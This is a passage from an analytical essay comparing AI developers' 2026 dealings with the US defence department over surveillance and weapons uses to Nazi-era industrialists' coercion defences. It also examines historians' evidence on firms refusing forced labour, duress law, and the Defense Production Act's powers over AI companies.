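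Anthropic therefore accepted an argument about competitors for training but rejected it for surveillance. These positions could be consistent if the company thinks that spying on a whole population is wrong whoever else does it, whereas whether it is wrong to train a risky model depends mainly on the overall outcome. But then the size of the punishment and the behaviour of rivals matter for some refusals and not for others, and the company should tell people which ones.

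### Stay in and limit the harm

OpenAI signed the agreement and then argued that it had protected more than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two prohibitions and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI relies on several other protections:

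- The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, which OpenAI says rules out fully autonomous weapons.
- OpenAI runs its own classifiers, programs that check requests and can block them.
- Its engineers and safety researchers, with security clearances, work alongside the users.
- The contract cites existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI can end it if the department breaks the terms.

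Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said that usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything". Her colleague Boaz Barak thought that people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff". Kahn (2026) reports both remarks in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. They have a point, given how little Anthropic could do to enforce its own restrictions. A company that can watch for misuse may prevent more of it than one that has a stricter contract but can't see how its model is used.

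Altman also said he had hurried in order to calm the dispute, which he feared might end with the government nationalising a developer or forcing one to supply it. OpenAI asked the department to offer every developer the same terms.

Some of OpenAI's own staff were unconvinced, and many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Leo Gao, who works on alignment there, called the additional restrictions "window dressing". Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the department can change its own policies at any time. OpenAI says the contract fixes those policies as they stand today. But the published clause forbids the AI to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control", and Bullock did not think this wording required the department to keep its current policy indefinitely.

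The clause on surveillance is better evidence that staying in can achieve something. That weekend Mulligan conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying commercial data. By Monday 2 March the company had negotiated new wording that prohibits "deliberate tracking" of Americans, including with purchased data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. These were real gains on the point that worried Amodei most, but they came after a public backlash, and a ban on "deliberate" tracking leaves room for argument about what an analyst intended. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled messages that week had only raised more doubts.

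Influence over safeguards also does not give a developer influence over operations. At a staff meeting a few days later, Altman said OpenAI would still design its own safety protocols, but on operations he told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* (2026).

### Does it matter that someone else would do it?

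OpenAI did not quite say that a less careful company would have taken the work if it had refused. But its case gains a lot of force from that thought, and xAI had in fact agreed to the department's terms too. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the underlying argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks the work is harmful but expects somebody equally good to take the job if he doesn't. The reasoning goes:

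1. What makes an act wrong is the harm it adds.
2. If I refuse, someone else will do the same thing just as well.
3. My refusal therefore prevents no harm.
4. So I do nothing wrong by accepting, and if my replacement would be more reckless than me, I do some good.

Glover took this argument seriously because he thought consequences mattered and that many people reject it without saying what is wrong with it. He distinguished it from the excuse that one's own share of a harm is too small to count. Suppose a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each steal one bowl. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a tiny contribution counts as a fraction of the total harm, not as zero.

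This argument defeats the excuse that one's share is small. It is weaker against the scientist, whose contribution may be large but would happen without him. In such cases, Glover stressed side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. Someone who wants the job will probably underrate these effects.

The second step is also often untrue, or becomes true only because people believe it. When Claude was the only model on the department's classified systems, Anthropic was not immediately replaceable, which had alarmed Michael. The deals with OpenAI and xAI changed that. If each company signs because it expects the others to sign, each is right about the others, but together they have created the situation that each cites as an excuse.

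Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for it, even if his own part makes no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen and planners took part and hardly any individual affected how many people died. If accountability required making a difference, almost nobody would be accountable for the firestorm. Kutz holds the participants accountable because each man saw himself as doing his part in a common project.

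Kutz's theory makes a strong case against a supplier that knowingly joins a surveillance programme. The case against OpenAI is weaker, because the company intends to help with lawful defence work and has tried to exclude surveillance. Much depends on how broadly one describes the common project, and the theory does not settle that for a general-purpose product.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) is more sympathetic to people who stay. It treats complicity as a matter of degree. Blame grows with the badness of the main wrong, how much the helper contributed, and how freely and knowingly the helper acted. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes it worse. A contribution can still count even if somebody else would have supplied it, because the wrong would have depended on it in some possible course of events.

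Lepora and Goodin also argue that complicity can be the right choice. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies ran refugee camps in which the killers had taken control and were stealing food. Some agencies left and others stayed. Those that stayed helped murderers regroup but also kept many innocent people alive, and Lepora and Goodin think agencies needed to weigh both effects carefully when deciding.

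A developer in OpenAI's position would probably find this the most useful of the three accounts. To use it, though, the developer would have to admit that it was contributing to whatever the department did with its models, keep checking whether its involvement still prevented more harm than it enabled, and leave once it did not.

### Whoever builds it cannot plead force

Other critics look at what the companies did before any official threatened them. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, asks why Anthropic was allowed to build its AI "in the first place". In its article, PauseAI misapplies Amodei's phrase "incompatible with democratic values" to Claude itself, when he was describing mass surveillance. PauseAI also says that no other developer defended Anthropic, although Altman had publicly called the supply-chain designation "a very bad decision".

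The question is still worth asking, because the developers had spent years telling governments how powerful their products would become. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that they cast themselves as the responsible stewards of a dangerous technology and failed to foresee that a government might agree it was dangerous but reject them as its stewards.

The World Socialist Web Site (2026) adds that Anthropic sought military work. In 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon and the data company Palantir to put Claude on classified networks, and in August 2025 it offered Claude to government agencies for $1. The outlet is strongly partisan, but Amodei himself stated that Anthropic "worked proactively" to supply the department and was the first to build custom models for national security customers. Anthropic could fairly answer that its contracts with the department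 had never included the two disputed uses, so it had reason to expect the restrictions to last.

Employees have also warned about the technology. In September 2026, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher there, who denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt" (Fortune, 2026). This shows that people inside the company knew about the danger, but not that they expected state coercion, which the argument also requires.

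Criminal law has a rule of this kind. Someone who joins a violent gang and later commits a robbery because its members threaten him may lose the defence of duress. Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress* denies the defence to a defendant who "recklessly placed himself in a situation" where duress was probable. Negligence is enough only if the crime itself can be committed negligently. New York State Senate's *Duress* denies the defence to anyone who entered the situation intentionally or recklessly. Judge Pierce, writing for a federal appeals court in 1979, stated a stricter rule, under which negligence also defeats the defence.

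The rule appears in international law too, at least in a dissenting opinion. In a 1997 war crimes appeal, Antonio Cassese wrote in dissent that the coerced person must not have voluntarily brought about the situation. He was thinking of people who freely join a unit whose members they know intend to commit crimes.

The legal scholar Paul Robinson proposed a different solution in his 1985 article "Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense". He would let the gang member plead duress for the robbery but hold him liable for joining the gang, depending on what he foresaw or intended when he joined. This fits the complaint against AI developers rather well, because critics fault their earlier decision to build.

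Either version is harder to apply to a developer. Recklessness means taking a serious risk without good enough reason, and a developer would say that medical research and ordinary business use were good reasons to build a general-purpose model. Someone who joins a gang has no comparable defence. The rule also requires that duress was probable, which is hard to judge when nearly every useful invention interests some army. It applies more naturally to narrower decisions, such as building a version of the model for classified networks or removing safeguards at a customer's request. Since February 2026, it has also been much harder for any American developer to say that it did not foresee the pressure.

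Even where the rule applies, it only removes an excuse and does not settle how a company that has already built the model should respond to the ultimatum.

### Comparisons with the German industrialists

The Forward's *For the titans of industry in Nazi Germany and Trump's America* compares two meetings. In February 1933, Hitler addressed 24 industrialists in Berlin, and Hermann Göring then collected 2.1 million Reichsmarks from them for the election campaign. In September 2025, 15 American technology executives dined with President Trump at the White House and praised him. The article concludes that silence and flattery from business leaders make it easier for a government to weaken democracy.

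The article does not accuse American technology leaders of war crimes, and it denies that they are "anything like the industrialists who built Hitler's arsenal". But it argues that their silence is worse in one way, because they live in a democracy that protects them if they speak. The Berlin meeting is also relevant to self-created predicaments, because anyone who helped to pay for Hitler's campaign was badly placed to plead fear of his police later, though he may not have foreseen in early 1933 how far the terror would go.

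New Lines Institute's *Preventing Industrialized Atrocity* moves directly from IG Farben to Palantir, Anduril and the Pentagon's negotiations over AI. It sensibly concludes that accountability must exist before atrocities occur, since the Nuremberg trials came only after immense destruction. But it wrongly says that companies were held responsible for war crimes; the tribunals tried only individuals. It also says little about coercion, the defence that won most of the Farben directors acquittal on the labour charge.

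Erica Eisen examines that defence in a Boston Review essay on the trials, which does not discuss AI. She thinks many of the claims of coercion were false, and agrees with Judge Hebert that Farben had leeway to set its own quotas. She also notes that the industrialists called business apolitical while claiming a patriotic duty to serve national goals. More broadly, she argues that it is a mistake to treat these men as monsters, because they saw themselves as ordinary businessmen. If she is right, The Forward's disclaimer is less reassuring than it sounds, because technology executives can be quite unlike Nazis and still make the same excuses.

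Luckey's argument suggests the best reason to reject the comparison, which is that an American supplier defers to a government that voters can remove and courts can overrule. The industrialists had neither protection. This difference weakens a modern plea of coercion, because a company that can go to court has an alternative to complying. It also strengthens the case for deference, but only while elections and courts keep working.

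### What the disagreements turn on

Part of the dispute is a factual one about what would happen to a company that refused. Thompson expects a government to destroy a company that insists on its independence, whereas Wiblin thought Anthropic had a good chance of winning in court and protecting the rest of the industry. But people who agreed on how much a company would probably lose could still disagree about how much loss it should accept, and about whether it should accept any if a competitor will supply the same thing the next day.

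The two companies also differ, less obviously, in how much they can know about the use of their models. Amodei promised not to "knowingly" supply a dangerous product, but his company could not see directly what the department did with Claude. OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff are meant to let it see more. This may help OpenAI stop a crime, but it will also make it difficult for the company to claim afterwards that it did not know.

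The remaining disagreement is over which threats excuse compliance. The Hawaii and New York statutes refer to unlawful force against a person, and nobody threatened Amodei with that. The department threatened the company's contracts, customers and control of its product. Anyone who thinks a company's ruin can excuse its directors' actions has to explain why the Krupp judges were wrong to say that losing a plant was not enough.

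## What refusal cost German firms

The Krupp judges expected a director who refused forced labour to lose his post or, in Alfried Krupp's case, his plant. The Flick and Farben tribunals expected much worse. All three were guessing, because they had heard little about anyone who had refused. Historians have since studied the companies' archives. They still disagree about how free German firms were, but most of what they have found is closer to the Krupp judges' guess.

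### How free firms were

The economic historians Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that private property in German industry was more than nominal. The state rationed materials and licensed production, but firms still had wide freedom to decide what to make and where to invest. Even for war projects, the state generally offered firms a choice of contracts instead of coercing them.

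Scherner's detailed study of these investment contracts found that many reduced a firm's risk in making what the regime wanted. A government that could just give orders would have had little reason to be so generous. Buchheim and Scherner also note that managers still worried about overcapacity and their traditional markets when they planned. A firm that wanted to keep making its old products could export them, because the regime needed foreign currency.

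Hayes (2009), a historian of IG Farben and the chemical firm Degussa, calls these claims half-truths in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*. He agrees that the regime preferred inducements but thinks Buchheim and Scherner ignore the threats that came with them. In September 1937, for example, Hitler said publicly that the state would take full control of business if private firms failed to carry out the Four Year Plan, his programme for self-sufficiency and rearmament.

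Buchheim argues that managers never took talk of nationalisation seriously, since nationalising industry would have done the regime more harm than good. Scherner adds that the regime seldom used force against businesses after 1936–37. Hayes responds by citing what executives wrote in private. In October 1938 Hermann Göring, who ran the Four Year Plan, demanded an extra billion Reichsmarks in export earnings and threatened to appoint a commissioner who could seize whole sectors. Seven leading industrialists met to discuss this. The memorandum of the meeting, apparently written by Ernst Poensgen, chairman of the steel combine Vereinigte Stahlwerke, warned that business "never has been in such danger as today".

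The next year the regime did appoint a coal commissioner with power to dictate output. Hayes argues that firms could still fear a threat the state had stopped carrying out, just as people had reason to worry about the atomic bomb during the Cold War.

His other evidence concerns things firms wanted to do but could not. In early 1939 Degussa asked for permits and materials to build two plants, for sodium and hydrogen peroxide. Johannes Eckell, the official responsible for the chemical industry and a former Farben employee, delayed both until 1942. By then Degussa believed it had lost its lead in both products to rivals Eckell had favoured. This kind of pressure does not show up in investment contracts, because firms do not sign contracts for factories the state will not allow.

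The German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45* (2009) printed Hayes's lecture, a response from Buchheim and Scherner, and Hayes's rejoinder. In *Big Steel and World War II*, Schanetzky says the matter is still controversial, although he thinks recent studies have found less coercion than people often assume. In a 2026 review of Hayes's latest book, the historian Kim Christian Priemel considers the two sides' findings compatible.

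That seems right for the question the tribunals faced. Hayes, the historian who puts the most weight on coercion, is more convincing about whether executives were frightened. But he usually says they feared losing markets or specialised knowledge to a more cooperative competitor or a new state firm, so the danger he describes was mainly to the business.

Hayes believes, for example, that Farben accepted the state's insistence on Auschwitz as the site for its factory only because its leaders feared for the synthetic rubber monopoly they had built with state help. This usefully corrects the Farben tribunal's majority, who said that nobody had compelled the company to build there. But fear for a monopoly is a poor excuse for using slave labour, and it does not explain why Farben's managers went to the SS for prisoners.

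### Junkers and the steel firms

Hugo Junkers received the harshest treatment of any major industrialist. He owned aircraft and engine works at Dessau that Göring's new Air Ministry wanted for rearmament. During 1933 the authorities threatened to prosecute him for treason until he signed over his patents and then a majority of the shares. They banned him from Dessau and kept him under house arrest in Bavaria, where he died in February 1935.

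Hayes lists this forced sale among the most spectacular exceptions to the regime's preference for inducements, and thinks such cases intimidated other firms. By 1939 Junkers, now a state company, was a threat to other firms. Hayes reports that General Motors' managers left the board of its German subsidiary, Opel, and agreed to make bomber parts to prevent Junkers from taking over Opel.

Junkers lost his liberty as well as his company, so his case counts against the Krupp judges' estimate of what refusal would cost. It does not support the directors' plea very well either, because the ministry wanted his company for itself. A manager who asked for fewer forced workers in 1942 was in a different position, since the state generally wanted him to keep running the plant.

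The state also coerced the steel firms, though less harshly. They preferred to buy iron ore from Sweden and Spain because Germany's own was low-grade and expensive to process. Wilhelm Keppler, the adviser around whom Himmler's circle had formed, suggested as early as February 1935 that the state might use force to change their minds. In December 1936 Göring said that an owner who would not exploit his mines must sell them to somebody who would. The following July he announced that a state-controlled company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, would take over ore fields at Salzgitter and that the private owners would get a minority of the shares.

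Stallbaumer (1999), in *Between Coercion and Cooperation*, describes how Poensgen and his colleague Albert Vögler drafted a memorandum opposing the plan and discussed it with other Ruhr industrialists. Göring monitored their discussions through hidden microphones, telephone taps and an informer. In late August he warned them that their opposition was beginning to look like sabotage. Flick and several others refused to sign, and the resistance collapsed. Stallbaumer and Hayes agree that the warning worked, although Stallbaumer calls it veiled and Hayes calls it blunt.

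The best evidence for the Flick tribunal's picture of the state is that Göring threatened some of the most powerful businessmen in Germany with criminal charges merely for writing a memorandum. As Stallbaumer says, nobody knows what he would have done if they had persisted. The steel firms had lost their ore fields by October 1938, but Poensgen, who had led the opposition, was still chairman of his company when he and the others met that month.

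### Flick's losses and gains

Flick was more careful than Poensgen. He attended the meetings held to oppose the Reichswerke while Steinbrinck negotiated with the state about handing over ore. On 13 August 1937 Göring wrote to thank him for being willing to oppose other industry leaders, and the Nuremberg prosecutors later used the letter as proof of a partnership between business and the regime. Stallbaumer doubts that it proves that much, because Flick kept attending the meetings and a week later was still arguing for a jointly owned company instead. He eventually gave up mines and invested in the Reichswerke.

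Within months Flick was using the same officials to get hold of Jewish property. He wanted the large lignite mines owned by the Julius and Ignaz Petschek groups. His group lobbied for weeks, and in January 1938 Göring authorised him to negotiate for both groups' holdings, but reserved the right to decide who would get the mines.

The Julius Petschek owners tried to protect themselves by selling to an Anglo-American holding company, whose representative, George Murnane, asked Flick for $16 million. As the persecution of Jews grew worse that spring, Murnane's bargaining position weakened, and in May he settled for about half that amount. Flick had sought the purchase himself, without being forced by any official. The state directed its threats at the sellers.

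The Ignaz Petschek group refused to sell, so officials used alleged tax offences as a pretext for seizing its property. To get some of that property, Flick had to offer the Reichswerke part of his own hard-coal mines in exchange. The negotiations were bad-tempered, and as war approached the state threatened to take his mines without compensation. Flick asked Göring for help, but Göring said he was busy.

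But in November 1939, Flick threatened to break off negotiations with a state company named after Göring. Officials at the economics ministry complained that his tactics were harming a country at war. He eventually received parts of the Petschek property, on terms he later called disappointing. The state had bullied him, but over a deal he had sought, and the penalty for resisting was worse terms.

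### Firms that turned down camp prisoners

None of these disputes was about forced labour. The most useful work on that subject is by the economic historian Mark Spoerer. In *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour* (2020), a translation of his 1999 article, Spoerer searched the existing histories for evidence of how firms came to use camp prisoners. For each decision, he asked whether the firm or the authorities had proposed it, whether the other side agreed, and, if not, who prevailed. He left out unclear cases, and he did not treat the presence of prisoners, or even a formal request for them, as proof that the firm had wanted them. His summary covers 33 decisions.

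| What happened | All firms | Private firms only |
|---|---|---|
| The firm asked for prisoners and the authorities agreed | 22 | 16 |
| The authorities proposed prisoners and the firm agreed | 3 | 2 |
| The authorities proposed prisoners and the firm successfully refused | 5 | 5 |
| The authorities forced prisoners on the firm | 1 | 1 |
| The firm asked for prisoners and the authorities refused | 2 | 0 |

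Four firms made the five refusals. Akkumulatorenfabrik, a battery maker in Hanover, refused prisoners in early 1941. Henschel's aircraft company refused them for its Staßfurt plant in June 1944, and the Benteler works refused them in Bielefeld, both after a visit to a camp. The Hamburg shipyard Blohm & Voss already used prisoners but refused to take more in autumn 1944 and again in early 1945.

These refusals are weak evidence of conscience. That same summer, Henschel asked for prisoners for another plant, at Schönefeld, and Blohm & Voss already had prisoners, whose conditions were worse than average. For the plea of necessity, though, the firms' motives matter less than their ability to refuse. Spoerer lists no punishment for any of the refusals in his table, but he compiled it to show who had won each argument, not what happened to the managers afterwards.

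Akkumulatorenfabrik was probably the only firm that had no choice, in early 1943. It had managed to refuse two years before, which suggests that firms had less freedom to refuse as the war went on. This fits Hayes's view that the state's control of labour and materials was almost complete from 1942, though later refusals by Henschel and Blohm & Voss show that it still had gaps. Akkumulatorenfabrik allowed for a monthly "fluctuation" of 8 or even 16 per cent among its prisoners, so it apparently knew the work would seriously harm them.

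Some of the firms that asked for prisoners also figured in the trials. Spoerer lists requests by Krupp for Auschwitz, Markstädt and, in summer 1944, Essen. He also lists one in September 1944 by the Gröditz steelworks, the Flick plant whose manager had tried to stop the SS from taking away sick inmates. For Gröditz he relies on an East German study from 1964, and he warns that East German historians often assumed a firm's consent without enough evidence. Still, he included only cases he thought almost beyond doubt. If he is right about Gröditz, the Flick judges were too ready to believe that the group's plants had merely accepted the workers they were given.

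Firms made these requests because they could find no German workers and armaments orders were lucrative. Later they also wanted to keep their plants and skilled staff intact until the war was over. A firm that did not ask for prisoners gave up, first of all, production. Low wages do not explain the requests very well. In 1944 a firm paid 4 Reichsmarks a day for an unskilled prisoner and 6 for a skilled one. In metalworking, an unskilled prisoner had to produce about 46 per cent as much as a German worker to be equally good value, and Spoerer estimates that he typically produced about 40 per cent as much.

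Turning down the authorities' own proposal was riskier. Spoerer thinks that refusing took courage and that a firm might lose orders, skilled workers or even a plant. These are serious losses for a company, but they are the kind the Krupp judges had in mind.

### Business, office and liberty

Historians have found that refusing state demands led to some losses for German firms much more often than others. The plea of necessity sounds most convincing when defendants lump these dangers together.

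Loss of business was by far the most common consequence of refusal. Examples include the ore fields, Flick's mines and Degussa's delayed plants. In 1934 the regime also forced unwilling firms to finance Brabag, a new maker of synthetic petrol. When IG Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibres, the state helped to set up five regional competitors.

Loss of office was less common, but it happened to some prominent men. Hayes names four chief executives removed during the war: Paul Reusch of the engineering group Gutehoffnungshütte, the aircraft makers Willy Messerschmitt and Ernst Heinkel, and the head of BMW. Not all of these removals show the consequences of refusal. Messerschmitt, for instance, lost the management of his company after a new aircraft, the Me 210, failed.

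The High Command dismissed General Thoenissen for refusing to deport French workers. He was not an industrialist, but his case is a better guide because his refusal concerned the labour programme itself. As an officer in wartime, he was under stricter discipline than any company director, so a director who claimed that he would have been killed for the same refusal needed to explain why he was in more danger than a general.

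Ewald Loeser, who was near the top of Krupp, resigned during the war, and the Gestapo arrested him only later, over the plot to kill Hitler. He had not openly protested against forced labour, so we cannot learn from his case what would have happened to a director who did. His resignation does show that a director who objected to his firm's conduct could leave rather than defy the regime, though he would have to give up a very good job.

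The third kind of loss, of life or liberty, would best support the plea, but it is the rarest in the evidence about industrialists. Junkers and Loeser both lost their freedom. So did Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had supported Hitler, then opposed the war and fled to Switzerland. The Vichy authorities caught him, and he was held in concentration camps until the war ended (Lustig 2011, *The Nature of the Nazi State*). Thyssen's and Loeser's offences were political, and Junkers had owned a company that the state wanted.

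Neither Spoerer nor Hayes describes an industrialist whom the state imprisoned or killed for declining forced workers. This does not prove that it never happened, but it is consistent with the experience of the men who left Himmler's circle unharmed. It also means that the Flick and Farben tribunals' central prediction has no known example.

### Refusing a contract and sabotaging an order

The Farben majority imagined an executive who openly defied the production schedule, and may well have been right that the regime would have treated him as a saboteur. The historians' evidence that the regime tolerated refusal mostly concerns an earlier stage, when a firm could still decline a contract or argue against a proposal to send it prisoners. The freedom of contract that Buchheim and Scherner describe was therefore of little use to a manager who had already signed.

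Firms could not always safely rely on this distinction. Göring had counted even a memorandum as "sabotage", and a firm that declined prisoners might later miss its quota for lack of workers and have to explain why. Even so, most managers who wanted to avoid camp labour could begin without defiance, by declining an order they had too few workers to fill or by saying that the plant was unsuitable for prisoners. The authorities sometimes gave way.

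Spoerer would hold a firm responsible for choosing to request prisoners if it had sought an armaments order knowing that only prisoners would be available to fill it, but not if the state had imposed the order and told the firm to get its workers from the SS. This is close to the reasoning about Flick's freight cars, but more people would be responsible under it, because a manager who seemed only to be meeting his quota in 1944 might have competed for the contract behind it.

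### How far to trust the evidence

Five refusals are few, given that several hundred thousand camp prisoners were working for German firms and building sites by the end of 1944. Spoerer found no studies of how construction companies made these decisions, although they probably used more prisoners than factories did. His cases also leave out deported civilians and ordinary prisoners of war, whom managers got through the labour offices. A plant that could do without camp prisoners may not have been able to run without any forced workers. Priemel's summary of Hayes's latest book suggests that the general pressure to use forced labour came from both firms and the regime, since employers asked for more forced workers than the regime could supply.

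The surviving records are also lopsided. By 1943 or 1944 managers could guess how the war would end, so those who had been forced to take prisoners had every reason to record this and keep the records, while those who had asked for prisoners had good reason to burn the files. Spoerer therefore considers it significant that he could identify only one clear case of force. He also admits a bias in the other direction, because many historians of forced labour have been critical of capitalism and more inclined to look for willing firms. Successful refusals probably left fewer records than forced deployments, since nobody had to justify them later, so there may have been more than five.

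Testimony from the trials is even weaker evidence. The directors said they had acted under compulsion. Oswald Pohl, who ran the SS office that hired out prisoners, said that firms got them only by asking. He faced a possible death sentence and had good reason to share the blame, and the Akkumulatorenfabrik case shows that his claim did not hold for every firm. Historians nonetheless quoted him against the directors for decades. Lindner remarks that writers on the Farben case still tend to argue for the prosecution or the defence.

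### Whose picture was closest

Lustig argues that the tribunals saw the Nazi state as a single authority with complete control over business. The prosecutors had drawn on the political scientist Franz Neumann, who described a regime of competing powers, and they treated the industrialists as equal partners in it. Flick's dealings with the Reichswerke fit neither description, because he was plainly not Göring's equal but could still bargain, stall and threaten to walk out.

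The Krupp judges came closest to describing what happened to industrialists who refused. They thought a director risked losing his plant or his post, which matches the great majority of known cases, and Spoerer's findings support their view that the firm had wanted the workers. But they made the position of a great industrialist sound too secure. Influential friends did not protect the steel firms from Göring in 1937, and Junkers lost more than his plant. Hebert was also too confident that Farben's managers could have avoided much of the slave labour, because five refusals are too few to support that conclusion, though he was right to doubt that they had no way to avoid any of it.

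The Flick judges and the Farben majority were right that fear was widespread, but probably wrong about what usually happened to a firm that refused forced labourers. They could not consult the company archives that historians have used since, so the acquittals may have been defensible on what they knew. A court that knew of Spoerer's cases would have to ask each manager whether he had ever tried to refuse.

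## What governments can do to a developer that refuses

An AI developer can look up most of the penalties for refusing the state, whereas a German steel director had to guess what would happen to him. Some of these penalties are modest. The main American statute for compelling defence production carries a maximum fine of $10,000 and a year in prison. Other measures have put more pressure on technology companies, including daily fines, lost customers and orders that took a product off the market. Several of these measures stayed secret for months or years.

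### What a state can ask for

A government might want any of five things from a developer:

- priority access, meaning the same product as everyone else gets, ahead of other customers;
- the removal of usage restrictions, so that the contract no longer forbids certain uses;
- a custom system, which the developer has to retrain or build for the purpose;
- the model weights, the files that let others run the model;
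- a halt to a line of research, or to the supply of a model.

Removing restrictions from a model is different from building a custom system. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. A government that objects only to the policy needs a new contract, but one that objects to the training needs the company's engineers to make a different model.

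Forcing a developer to hand over a model's weights is the hardest measure to undo. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer and retrain it to remove behaviours the developer built in.

An order to halt research differs from the other demands because it requires the developer to do less for the state. Stopping research is unlikely to be a war crime, so a developer that obeys will rarely need the coercion defence that the Nuremberg defendants sought.

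### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The day after Hegseth threatened to use it, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein published *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), which separates two powers in the Act's first title.

The government routinely uses one of these powers, and nobody seriously disputes that it has it. It can require a company to fill government orders before others, which for an AI developer would mean giving the government priority on its servers.

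The other power goes much further. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But presidents have seldom allocated anything since that war, and the courts have barely tested how far the power extends.

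President Biden has already applied the Act to AI in a milder form, using a different title, on gathering information, to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. This makes it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had also predicted that the Act's application to AI could be "substantial".

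Lawyers disagree about whether the government can order a product that a company does not yet make. Some federal agencies think it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge who has studied the Act, argues that if Congress wanted to grant this power it should have said so clearly, and it did not. The regulations partly support him, because a company may normally reject a priority order for "an item not supplied", although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers under vague statutes.

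Either side could win a dispute over a demand to drop usage restrictions. The government would argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and the Act lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government. Anthropic had already given the Defense Department looser terms than it gave commercial customers, which slightly weakens its argument. The company could answer that it had never dropped the two disputed restrictions for the department.

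Forced retraining would be harder for the government to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But forced retraining might also violate a company's free speech rights by making it build a model that expresses values it rejects. The courts have not settled whether training a model counts as expression. The lawyer Joel Dodge, quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said the government had never used the Act to force a company to make a product it thought unsafe, or to dictate terms of service.

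The Act does not clearly give the government power to take the weights. It originally let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953, according to Congressional Research Service testimony to Congress (Levin, 2025). The government might instead order a copy under a compulsory contract, but a developer that sells only access to its models would have a good argument that it does not supply weights.

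In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without a statute that authorized it. The companies sued at once, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months. The law on military conscription does let the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order to supply the armed forces, and the company's officers risk up to three years in prison. Congress wrote that law with factories and mines in mind, so it is unclear whether it would cover the files that make up an AI model.

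Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under the Defense Production Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a large company. Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $10,000 about every seven seconds. The prison term is more serious because prosecutors could charge executives personally. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied it would risk much larger fines for contempt.

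For this reason, Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a court can sometimes do within days. The developer could instead refuse and wait for prosecutors to act, but its executives would risk prison over an unsettled point of law. The uncertainty also helps the government. Baker observed that an available power is sometimes "sufficient leverage" even if nobody invokes it.

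Congress must also renew the Act regularly. Most of it lapsed in autumn 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority contracts until Congress revived it (Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). The president signed the latest extension in early September 2026 (GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). It moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the Act by five years and change some of its terms.

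### Immunity for companies that comply

The Defense Production Act protects companies that obey it. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019), a company does not have to pay damages or penalties for anything it did or failed to do because it was obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This clause stays in force when the rest of the Act lapses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

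The protection is incomplete. During the Vietnam War, the government used the Act to order the herbicide Agent Orange from several chemical companies. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses sued, and the manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million. One of them, Hercules, paid nearly $19 million and asked the government to reimburse it. The Supreme Court ruled against Hercules in 1996. It held that the clause could give a company a defence in court, but did not oblige the government to reimburse a company that settled.

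The clause is also only American law. It may well stop a lawsuit in California, but a foreign or international court would not have to follow it.

Congress protected American telephone companies from lawsuits after they had already cooperated with the government. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, AT&T and others helped the National Security Agency monitor calls and emails without the usual court orders. Newspapers exposed the programme in late 2005, and customers filed more than forty lawsuits. In July 2008 Congress required courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified one of several grounds, including that the company had acted on a written request stating that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. A judge dismissed most of the cases in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in 2012.

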